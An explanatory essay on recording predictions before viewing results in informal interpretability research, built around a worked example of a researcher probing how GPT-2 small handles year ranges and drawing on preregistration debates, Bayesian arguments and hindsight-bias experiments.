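# Writing down predictions before looking at results in informal interpretability research

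## How informal interpretability research works, and what it means to predict first

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following, so a language model can answer a question correctly without anyone knowing how it got there. Much interpretability research is informal. One person, or a team of two or three, runs many quick analyses on a model that anyone can download and publishes the findings on a blog or a forum such as LessWrong, often without anyone reviewing them first.

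Some of these researchers write down what they expect before they look at a result, so that they cannot later convince themselves they knew it all along. This is a light version of preregistration, used in medicine and psychology, which requires researchers to file their hypotheses and planned analyses before examining the data. Whether writing down predictions makes interpretability findings more reliable depends heavily on how researchers work from hour to hour.

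### A day in a notebook

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a small language model handles dates. When a sentence begins "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model nearly always continues with a number above 32. The researcher opens a notebook (a document that holds code, plots and notes together), loads the model and runs fifty such sentences through it. The code saves the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has twelve layers of computation, and each outputs 768 of these numbers for every word or piece of a word.

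A single activation sometimes has a plain meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron, one of a network's small computing units, whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise. If changing that activation also pushes the output towards or away from blue things, the researcher can reasonably conclude that the neuron represents blue. But neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that they take to represent something a human can name. For example, researchers have found a direction for refusal, a fixed mix of increases and decreases across many activations that steers a chat model towards or away from declining a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not be the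 only way the model represents refusal.

By late morning the researcher has a plot in which layer 9 stands out. The researcher could follow this up with a probe, a simple model trained to read a piece of information from activations. Here the probe might learn to tell from layer 9 whether the starting year falls in the first or second half of its century. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring and that they work. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes a known limit of probes, which is that high accuracy shows that the information can be read from the activations but not that the model uses it.

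Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. The researcher replaces them with activations from another input and sees how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The researcher saves activations from the Italian prompt and inserts them, one place at a time, while the model processes the French one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carry whatever differs between the prompts. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

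A researcher with no particular concept in mind can search for concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to split activations into many features, with only a few active at once. The researcher names each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. One feature might respond to cats in general, while a larger SAE may have separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats.

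A full account of a mechanism takes a lot of computing and researcher time, as Barez and colleagues rightly say, but each step is fast. Patching fifty sentences on a small model takes a minute or two. The researcher sees the predicted year shift, forms a hunch ("layer 9 stores the starting year") and runs a follow-up analysis, meaning one that checks or extends something noticed in earlier results. After a few more rounds, the researcher has six good plots and an explanation that connects them, and can post them on the forum two or three days after making the first plot. AI is making this process even faster. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that chooses, runs and adjusts interpretability experiments from a library of 32 methods. When an analysis takes almost no time or effort, a researcher can try a great many before posting one.

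### The choices behind a plot

Each plot in that post rests on decisions that could have gone another way. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* describes an imaginary study in which five decisions, each with five defensible options, make 3,125 (5⁵) ways to analyse the same data. In the date project, twelve layers, four ways of wording the sentence and three measures of success already make 144 combinations.

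Researchers commonly choose a layer by training a probe at every layer, and often at every word position too, and keeping the best. The rule for "best" can change the finding. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures how much worse a probe trained on textbook prose does on other styles of medical language, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model's gap was 0.064 when the best layer was picked separately for each style, and 0.177 when a single layer was picked using only textbook data.

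*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compared a probe with a model's own answers at locating an artificial signal planted in the model's activations. At one common setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. When the researchers chose the planting setting to suit the model's answers, the model reached 89.6%. A reader who saw only the common setting might conclude that the model cannot report on its own internal states. The paper guards against that reading. It also discloses, as few forum posts do, that the researchers chose the main setting after looking at the sweep of settings.

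The prompts and the measure matter as much when the goal is to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) redrew their example sentences at random from the same pool and repeated the search. Across their models and tasks, two circuits found this way shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They then held the data fixed and changed the settings. When a small Llama model had to continue a date range with a later year, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections with three in common, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%, so a researcher could not have used that check to choose between them.

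Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits, so a claim about "the" date circuit may be true for one sentence template and false for another. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that an even smaller choice, how to break ties in the scores, also mattered. They listed the ten most important attention heads (components that move information between words) in two versions of a model. The lists overlapped heavily when ties were broken by a fixed rule, but much less when ties were broken at random.

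Someone writing about an SAE must also choose which features to show. Sharkey and colleagues mention an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features. A post has room for perhaps ten, and the author naturally picks those that are easy to name. The names may also be wrong, because reading the most strongly activating texts often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

Few of these choices reach the write-up, which can usually be explained without dishonesty. Replacing a prompt set that gave an unclear plot can feel like fixing a bug, and the researcher soon deletes the notebook cell that produced the plot. *Preregistration* points out that people who decide as they go easily forget the alternatives they could have chosen, or never notice them. Leaving out such details is also customary. Sheng and Fu observe that circuit studies typically leave some of their decisions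 implicit, and Méloux and colleagues observe that these studies seldom report how stable a circuit is. Sharkey and colleagues say that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, partly because checking a hypothesis takes so much time and thought.

### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory analysis means looking at data to find out what might be going on, without testing a prediction. The researcher's whole morning was exploratory, and this was appropriate because nobody could have written a sensible hypothesis about layer 9 before seeing that it stood out. Nanda (2025) makes exploration a separate stage, before hypothesis testing, in *How I Think About My Research Process*. Confirmatory analysis tests a stated hypothesis on data that did not suggest it. A post-hoc explanation is one that the researcher forms after seeing the result it explains. It may well be correct, but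 the result cannot count as a test of it, since the researcher built the explanation to fit that result.

A follow-up analysis is still exploratory if the researcher patches layer 9 on the same fifty sentences, tries three measures and keeps the clearest. It is confirmatory if the researcher first writes "patching layer 9 will change the year in at least 60% of sentences" and then runs fifty new sentences. New sentences are easy to generate, which gives interpretability an advantage over psychology. *Preregistration* recommends holding out data that nobody looks at until the final test, but notes that dividing a dataset makes each part smaller and so less able to reveal an effect. A researcher who can generate another thousand sentences mostly avoids this problem. However, the new sentences go through the same model, so a pattern that holds for all of them may still be a quirk of that model.

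### Three grades of commitment

To record a prediction, the researcher writes down what they expect a result to be before seeing it. This takes a minute or two, and one line in the notebook is enough, with the date, the expected result and how sure they are. But unless that line also names the layer, the sentences and the measure, the researcher can still choose among most of the 144 combinations.

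Preregistration is a fixed, time-stamped record of hypotheses and planned analyses that researchers make before they examine the data. The template in *Preregistration* has eight questions, which cover whether any data already exist, the hypothesis, the measures, the conditions to compare, the exact analyses, what to exclude, how much data to collect, and anything else to register. A registry such as the Open Science Framework stores a read-only copy. Researchers may depart from the plan as long as they say so. For the date project, the answers might take an hour or two, or longer if the team disagrees about thresholds. This is a guess, and Hostler (2023) complains that discussions of the extra work in open research often stay abstract. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered their own work, described the effects they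 had experienced or expected, which are summarized in the subtitle as "better science but more work". *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies and found that preregistered ones took no longer to publish than others.

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the researchers collect the data. The journal commits to publishing the paper whether the result is dull or exciting, and reviewers can correct the design before the study begins. Review usually takes weeks or months, which is acceptable for a trial that runs for a year but far too long for an analysis that takes minutes.

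The speed of this research also makes a time stamp weaker evidence. A psychologist who registers a plan in March and recruits volunteers in April could not have seen the results when writing the plan. An interpretability researcher could run an analysis, then write and register a "prediction" within fifteen minutes. The time stamp shows when the text existed, but not what its author had already seen. A private record is therefore of little value as proof to strangers, though it can still help an honest researcher avoid self-deception.

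### Keeping score

Predictions are more useful when they include a credence, which is the probability a person gives to a statement. Calibration is how closely credences match how often the predictions come true. If a researcher is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the predictions they call 80% likely come true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between credence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

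Suppose the date researcher records three predictions before the afternoon's follow-up analyses.

| Prediction | Credence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching layer 9 changes the year in at least 60% of new sentences | 0.9 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| A probe at layer 9 reads the half-century with at least 80% accuracy | 0.7 | 1 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| The patching effect is as large when the sentences are reworded | 0.8 | 0 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

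The squared gaps add up to 0.74, and a third of that is about 0.247. Two of the three predictions came true, but the score is barely better than the 0.25 from giving every prediction 50%, because the one confident miss accounts for 0.64 of the total. Three predictions are too few to call the researcher overconfident, since judging calibration takes dozens. Even a perfectly calibrated researcher with these credences would miss at least one about half the time, because the probability of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50, if the results are independent.

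Because the third prediction was written down and failed, the researcher can hardly post that layer 9 stores the starting year in general. They have to limit the claim to the original wording or do more work first. Without the record, they could easily have decided that the reworded sentences were badly made and left them out.

Recording a prediction before a follow-up analysis might make the published claim more likely to be true, or it might only train the researcher's judgement. A researcher could get better at guessing results while their posts stay as unreliable as before, if the predictions don't affect what goes into the posts. To show an effect on the claims, someone would have to compare findings that had predictions behind them with similar findings that had none, and see which hold up when others check them. A falling Brier score doesn't show that the claims are more reliable.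 It isn't even firm evidence of better judgement, since a researcher can lower it by predicting only results they are already nearly sure of.

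## Why the order of prediction and result might matter, and the case that it does not

The theoretical case for predicting first rests on selection, which happens when someone tries many things and reports the ones that worked. Suppose a researcher's hunch is false, but each test of it has a 5% chance of showing an effect anyway. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Similarly, if a network layer has 128 channels (units that each compute their own number), and each independently has a 1% chance of looking meaningful by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. A researcher who searches the layer for something to write about will usually find it, even if none of the channels means anything.

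Real analyses aren't independent. Three measures computed on the same fifty sentences tend to rise and fall together, which lowers these figures somewhat. But a researcher who works fast may try far more than twenty analyses.

Giving each hunch many tries can greatly reduce the share of findings that are real. Suppose one hunch in ten is right, and a single test passes 80% of true hunches and 5% of false ones. If researchers test 1,000 hunches once each, 80 true ones and 45 false ones pass, so nearly two thirds of the passes are real. If every hunch gets twenty independent tries and needs only one success, almost all of the 100 true hunches pass, along with about 577 false ones, so only about one pass in seven is real.

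The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the example of a study that Leslie Kish described in 1959. Investigators compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. They found several high correlations, but they had compared so many pairs that chance alone would probably have produced some.

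### One analysis can be enough

A researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out on his blog in 2014 that the analysis can still depend on what the data happened to look like. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* retells an example from Gelman and Eric Loken. A social scientist expects Democrats to do better on a maths test about healthcare and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the difference appears only among men, the scientist can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the scientist can suggest that women are more sensitive to context. The scientist would have counted either pattern as a success, despite running only one test and never feeling that they were fishing for a result.

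In the date project, the researcher might glance at a plot of all twelve layers and then test only the one that stands out, using the same fifty sentences. If each layer has an independent 5% chance of a bump big enough to pass the test, at least one will have such a bump 46% of the time, and the researcher will choose it. The researcher could then sincerely report one test and one hit without mentioning the eleven layers ruled out by eye.

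### Prediction and accommodation

Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued about the more general question of whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means building the theory to fit a fact already known. William Whewell thought that correct predictions carried special weight, because a theory could not foretell a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made first.

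A simple Bayesian view agrees with Keynes. Bayes' rule says how far evidence should shift the odds between a hypothesis and an alternative:

new odds = old odds × P(data given the hypothesis) ÷ P(data given the alternative)

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, depends on what the hypothesis implies and what the data are, not on when someone wrote the hypothesis down.

The history of science also counts against a strict rule that the prediction must come before the result. Before Einstein proposed general relativity, astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way they couldn't explain. Choi recounts that scientists still took the drift as strong support for general relativity, because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. Many philosophers therefore now ask whether the theorist used the data, instead of whether the theory came first.

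Bayes' rule can handle accommodation, where a hypothesis is fitted to a known result, without using the date the hypothesis was written, as long as the person applying it is careful. Suppose the researcher divides GPT-2 small's twelve layers into four groups of three and asks which group, when patched, changes the year most. If the differences are only noise, each group has a 25% chance of coming top. Under one hypothesis, layers 7 to 9 have an 85% chance and each other group has 5%. If layers 7 to 9 come top, the likelihood ratio against noise is 0.85 ÷ 0.25, or 3.4. Someone who began at even odds should now be at 3.4 to 1, a credence of 77% in the hypothesis.

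A colleague believes the model stores the starting year in one of the four groups but has no view about which. This hypothesis gives each of the four outcomes a 25% chance, as noise does, so the result should not change its odds. But after seeing the plot, the colleague may well say "I think it's stored in layers 7 to 9" and claim the same 3.4.

The error is in the starting odds. If the colleague began at even odds that the model stores the year in one place, the layers 7 to 9 version had only a quarter of that, or 0.25 to 1. The result raises it to 0.85 to 1 and cuts each of the other three versions from 0.25 to 0.05, so the four still add up to 1. The plot is therefore good evidence about where the model stores the year, if it stores it in one place, but no evidence that it stores it in one place. The philosopher John Worrall calls this conditional confirmation.

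A Bayesian who remembers to divide by four doesn't need to know when the prediction was made. But people forget to divide, and hindsight bias (the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was) makes it seem that nobody would have taken the other three versions seriously. Writing down a prediction helps because the colleague has to name a group, or admit to having no view, while all four are still possible.

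Some claims don't need a prediction written in advance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of computing a class's average test score and then hypothesizing that this is the class's average. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data, and it could hardly be better supported. "The model continued 47 of these 50 sentences with a later year" is the same kind of claim. The order of prediction and result becomes a concern when the researcher explains why the model did this.

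### The date as indirect evidence

Patrick Maher's coin example shows how order can matter without being part of the evidence. One person watches 99 apparently random coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down predictions for all hundred flips beforehand, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction for the last flip more, because 99 lucky guesses in a row are so improbable that this person almost certainly has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. The two people then seem about equally trustworthy, since anyone can see the pattern.

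Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the value of prediction through overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a dataset as well as its real pattern. In their example, Penny builds a theory on the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, whereas Annie builds hers after seeing all the same data. An onlooker who can inspect both theories can compare their Akaike scores. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters, so a theory with more parameters has to fit better to earn the same score. Once the onlooker has both scores, or finds that Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it no longer matters who predicted what. If the onlooker can't inspect the theories, Penny's success is a sign that she did not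 overfit.

Readers can easily check whether a probe could have overfit. A probe that reads all 768 activations from one layer has at least 768 adjustable weights. If it is trained on only fifty sentences, it can nearly always separate them perfectly whatever their labels, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Anyone who knows those two numbers will distrust perfect accuracy on the training sentences, whatever the researcher predicted. But nobody can count the adjustable parameters in a verbal explanation such as "Layer 9 stores the starting year", and a reader of a forum post rarely knows how many other explanations the author tried. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often readers of real science lack this kind of information, but readers of informal interpretability research often do, and a recorded prediction then gives them some information that the claim alone does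 not.

### What the critics say

Many critics of preregistration accept the arithmetic but say it misses the real problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a test can tell theories apart only if its statistical model matches the theory well. When the match is poor, better statistics won't help, and they see little reason to expect preregistration to lead to better theories. They also hold, in a passage quoted in *Preregistration*, that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary". The psychologist Greg Francis, in a comment reproduced in *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), asks what the point is of preregistering an experiment if no theory predicts its outcome.

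This objection applies with some force to the date project. The researcher predicts that patching layer 9 will change the year in at least 60% of new sentences. That follows if layer 9 stores the starting year, but also if it merely passes on what earlier layers worked out, or carries a general signal for "a larger number comes next". If the predicted result has a 90% chance under the favoured account and an 80% chance under a rival, success multiplies the odds between them by only 1.125. The researcher would then learn almost nothing about which account is right, even with the prediction written down first.

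The claim that theory determines the comparisons applies less well to interpretability. No existing theory specifies which layer, wording or measure to use, which is why the project had 144 combinations. With so many options, a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the data can still produce a spurious result. A weak theory makes a recorded prediction less informative, but it also leaves the researcher more choices that need restraining.

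Preregistration lets readers compare what researchers planned with what they did, which Rubin (2020) calls historical transparency. In *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin doubts that this adds much to "contemporary transparency", in which researchers give clear reasons for their present hypotheses and analyses and make their data public. This alternative is realistic for a small language model. If a result comes from one layer of a twelve-layer model, anyone can download the model and try the other eleven.

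Gelman's reservations are more practical. A preregistered study with noisy measurements and a poor design is still a poor study. He also separates a complete plan, which limits the choice of analyses, from a bare-bones public note, which mainly lets people learn about projects that later came to nothing. He was happy to write the notes, but he said a complete plan would have been impossible for much of his own research, because many of his most important applied results were patterns he and his colleagues noticed only after a long time with the data. A one-line recorded prediction is closer to the note. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a similar dispute among psychologists, some of whom suggested that exploratory model building gains little, if anything, from preregistration.

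Defenders reply that being open about the final analysis doesn't remove choices the researcher made without noticing. Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, say that preregistration reduces this unnoticed flexibility and so makes uncertainty better calibrated, though they admit that deciding in advance takes practice. Daniel Lakens argues that a plan lets outsiders judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely the hypothesis was to fail if it was false. On this view, a researcher who predicts a result that three rival accounts all predict has run a mild test, and the record makes that easy to see.

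Choi adds that a registry can keep a record of failures. A reader who sees twenty coin flips alternate perfectly between heads and tails will suspect a pattern, but not if they know that the plan called for 35 flips and the author dropped fifteen. Choi thinks it is still unclear whether preregistration works well in practice, and defends it on principle while evidence is being gathered.

*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that predicting first can do harm because of the motives it creates. As Choi summarizes the argument, researchers who have committed themselves to a prediction have a reason to tamper with data that might refute it, perhaps without realizing, whereas someone who will accept whatever explanation fits has less to gain from tampering. The date researcher who gave 80% to the reworded sentences had this motive for calling them badly made. Choi answers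 that a preregistration also fixes the sampling and the analysis, which limits the tampering. A notebook entry that records only the expected result fixes neither, so Choi's answer does not cover it.

### When new data can do the job

Interpretability researchers can often get most of the benefit of writing down predictions by testing their claims on new data, which they can generate. The date researcher can search all 144 combinations on the first fifty sentences, freeze the code for the best one and run it once on fifty new sentences. A false claim then has only a 5% chance of passing, however many combinations the researcher searched. As long as the researcher runs the final test only once, it makes no difference whether they wrote down a prediction or expected the claim to pass.

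It is harder to stick to testing a claim only once when new data take a minute to generate. If the claim fails on the new sentences, the researcher can decide that they were an odd batch and generate another fifty. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing on each batch, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five batches and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A psychologist who has used up the only held-out data cannot retest a claim this way.

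Held-out data also can't replace a decision rule, which states in advance which results would count for the hypothesis, against it, or neither. Suppose a researcher finds that an effect peaks at layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 small, then tests a model with 32 layers. The corresponding layer is roughly 24, but if the effect peaks at layer 20 or 28, the researcher may feel that this is close enough. The new model is a fair test only if they said beforehand what "close enough" means. Similarly, someone who has named an SAE feature "historical dates" and finds it active on a price of $1,732 has to decide whether this is a counterexample. That is much easier to decide honestly before seeing how many such cases there are.

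If a result depends on a quirk of the template or the model, testing more sentences like the old ones will not reveal it. With a small model, it is practical to retrain with a few new random seeds (the numbers that set its random starting point) and to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, where the claimed effect should be absent. Outsiders usually have only one version of a large commercial model and cannot train a second. Recording a prediction does not solve that problem either, since the prediction concerns the same single network.

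A held-out test doesn't show which claims the researcher dropped before reaching it. If a team starts twenty projects on effects that don't exist and takes each to an honest final test, one will pass on average, and readers may see only that one. A record of every prediction would also show them the nineteen that failed.

### A dollar and thirty seconds

Researchers who run psychology experiments on language models have debated whether cheap experiments need preregistration. They give models economic games, questionnaires and moral dilemmas and study the answers. Vaccaro (2026) observes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that these studies often have no test set to hold out, because the prompts are custom-made and the experiment is itself the evaluation.

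The case against comes from the economist John Horton, who ran versions of well-known economics experiments on GPT-3 for about $50 in total in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). He argued that a registry works for ordinary experiments because each has a substantial fixed cost. Once a run costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, he wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". He preferred a norm that anyone should be able to copy the code, rerun the experiment at the push of a button, and change the wording to see whether the result holds.

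Vaccaro attributes this line to Horton and two co-authors, but it comes from the version that Horton wrote alone. In the later version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning drop the line and concede that researchers can easily keep changing a prompt until they get the answer they want. They propose public code and many variations of each prompt. In one experiment, they gave models different political views and asked how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Right-leaning agents generally found the increases fairer, even when the researchers reworded the question or tried to reverse the result. When they translated the prompts, however, "liberal" agents came out slightly to the right of the moderates.

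Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that running another experiment is very easy. A researcher can search until something works, and readers of the paper won't see the search. To show how many versions a researcher could choose from, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant starting number pull an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index she used. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could truthfully report the bias in three models from different companies and leave out most of the versions, which gave different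 results.

Researchers can easily produce an impressive claim if they choose which models to report after seeing the results. If each model has an even chance of showing a pattern, three models named in advance will all show it one time in eight. If six models are tested, at least three will show it about two times in three. Vaccaro's reply to those who think open code is enough is that public code for the three successes wouldn't reveal that six models were tested. A large set of reported variations, as in the snow shovel experiment, is harder to fake, but the authors still choose which variations to include.

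Vaccaro claims that preregistration slows researchers down as the cost of experiments once did. This is the weak point in her case, because researchers can still run a quick experiment before registering it. In her template, researchers attest that they have not begun collecting data, but she accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie.

The part of the template that covers pilot runs is more useful for an honest team. There, researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether any early results shaped the final hypothesis. Vaccaro says that trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is not misconduct, but that readers need to know about it because the researchers may have chosen the prompt that produced the pattern they expected. In the date project, one sentence would be enough to disclose that the researcher tried twelve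 layers, four wordings and three measures on the first fifty sentences, and set the 60% threshold after seeing those results.

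## Experiments on hindsight and on forecasting research results

The colleague who saw the plot and then said "I think it's stored in layers 7 to 9" was susceptible to hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied for fifty years. A private record of predictions is useful mainly if people can't accurately recall what they expected before seeing a result. Experiments suggest that they often can't, although some recent replications have failed. Experiments on forecasting measure how often researchers' expectations are right, and whether researchers can tell which of their expectations to trust.

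### Judging a war after learning who won

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known hindsight experiments in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating the outcome. Each of these groups read a different one of four possible outcomes, so three of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

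The table gives the average estimates, in per cent, from the hundred students who took the test in English, with twenty in each group.

| Outcome the group read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate, peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
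| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Each group that read an outcome rated it more likely than the group that read none. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three other events (a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy). Reading about an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled the odds.

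A rise of this kind isn't always an error. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue. After two reds and two blues, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, that is some evidence that the urn holds more blue than red, so the estimate should go up (to 4/7, or about 57%, if every mix was equally likely at the start). Similarly, a researcher who sees layer 9 stand out has learned something about the network, but would be mistaken to think they would have predicted it that morning.

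Fischhoff's second experiment tested for that mistake. Eighty students read an outcome and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the outcome 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't known it, not much less than the original 10.8. In a third experiment, students guessed how people who didn't know the outcome had answered. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points. A researcher who tells a colleague that a result was obvious may therefore be wrong about what the colleague could have predicted, as well as about what the researcher had expected.

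Students also rated how much each detail in the passage had mattered, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who took the test in Hebrew rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on average if they believed that the British had won, 4.11 if they believed that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 if they had read no outcome. So the outcome changed which facts looked important, and post-hoc explanations in interpretability probably form in a similar way. A researcher who sees a plot peak at layer 9 can easily think of reasons why a late layer should hold the starting year, but would have thought of other reasons if the peak had been at layer 3.

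### When the outcome is a scientific result

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, studied a situation closer to a researcher's by asking people to judge the results of scientific studies. Everyone read how a study worked. Some then learned the result, while others only considered it as a possibility. People who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to replicate. That belief could do harm in informal research, because someone who feels sure that a result will replicate has less reason to spend ten minutes testing it on fifty new sentences.

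Chen and colleagues repeated parts of both papers in 2021. FORRT's atlas of replications lists an effect size of 0.60 among 890 people for Fischhoff's second experiment, in the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, and 0.40 among 608 people for the other paper, in the entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. These effect sizes are the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, 0.40 means that a random person who knows the result will rate it above a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

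Two other replications failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered a repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowing the outcome. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave an effect size of 0.12. FORRT also lists a 2024 replication by Pinto that found no significant effect. Both failures concern the passages about history and therapy, while the one recorded replication of the test with scientific results succeeded. The bias probably exists, but its size seems to depend heavily on the people and the materials. No one in these replications judged a result from their own project, where a researcher knows more and has more reason to want to have been right.

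In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) also found little hindsight bias about scientific results. They ran the same experiment with 112 online workers and then with 166 psychology students. Some participants read about four studies without the results, some also read the results, and some read the results with an explanation. All of them then tried to explain how each study could have come out differently, and rated how surprising the real result was and how likely it was to repeat. Munnich and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that knowing the result would make alternatives harder to imagine, but this did not reliably happen, and few of the other differences were significant.

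They suspect that explaining an alternative removed the bias. This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because every participant explained an alternative. Another possible reason for the weak result is that participants who didn't know the outcome had to begin by explaining why it might happen, which could have made it seem more likely to them too.

Some earlier experiments that Munnich and colleagues review suggest that explanations can make a result seem more obvious or harder to stop believing. In a 1995 study by Wong, people read about research on teaching methods, with either the real result or its opposite. An explanation made the result they had read seem more obvious. In a 1980 study by Anderson and colleagues, people explained why taking risks made someone a better firefighter, or a worse one, and kept believing it after they learned that the data were fake. An interpretability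 researcher who finds a bug in the code that produced a plot is in a similar position. The researcher has often written down an explanation a day earlier, and may keep believing it after discarding the plot.

### Warnings, alternatives and records

Knowing about hindsight bias gives little protection against it, so reminding a team to beware of it is likely to help very little. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff told people about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they showed it anyway. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work.

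Thinking about other outcomes has better support. Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank, but didn't disappear, when people had to consider how a study could have turned out otherwise. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Sanna and colleagues in which people who wrote two thoughts about a different ending to the Gurkha war came to see that ending as more likely. People who had to write ten saw it as less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the ending was far-fetched. Considering one or two serious alternatives to "layer 9 stores the starting year" may therefore reduce hindsight bias more than considering a long list.

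In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one and stating their confidence. This brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. When people chose an answer first and then listed reasons, only reasons against their choice helped. It is therefore useful for someone recording a credence of 0.8 to also write down a reason the prediction might fail.

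Another remedy is to consult records made at the time. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an essay on how people learn from history, recommends looking for the original uncertainty around past events in documents such as transcripts and diaries. One example is a notebook of the shares an investor considered before choosing one. The essay also mentions Douglas Freeman, a biographer of Robert E. Lee, who tried to stay ignorant of later events while writing about each period of Lee's life.

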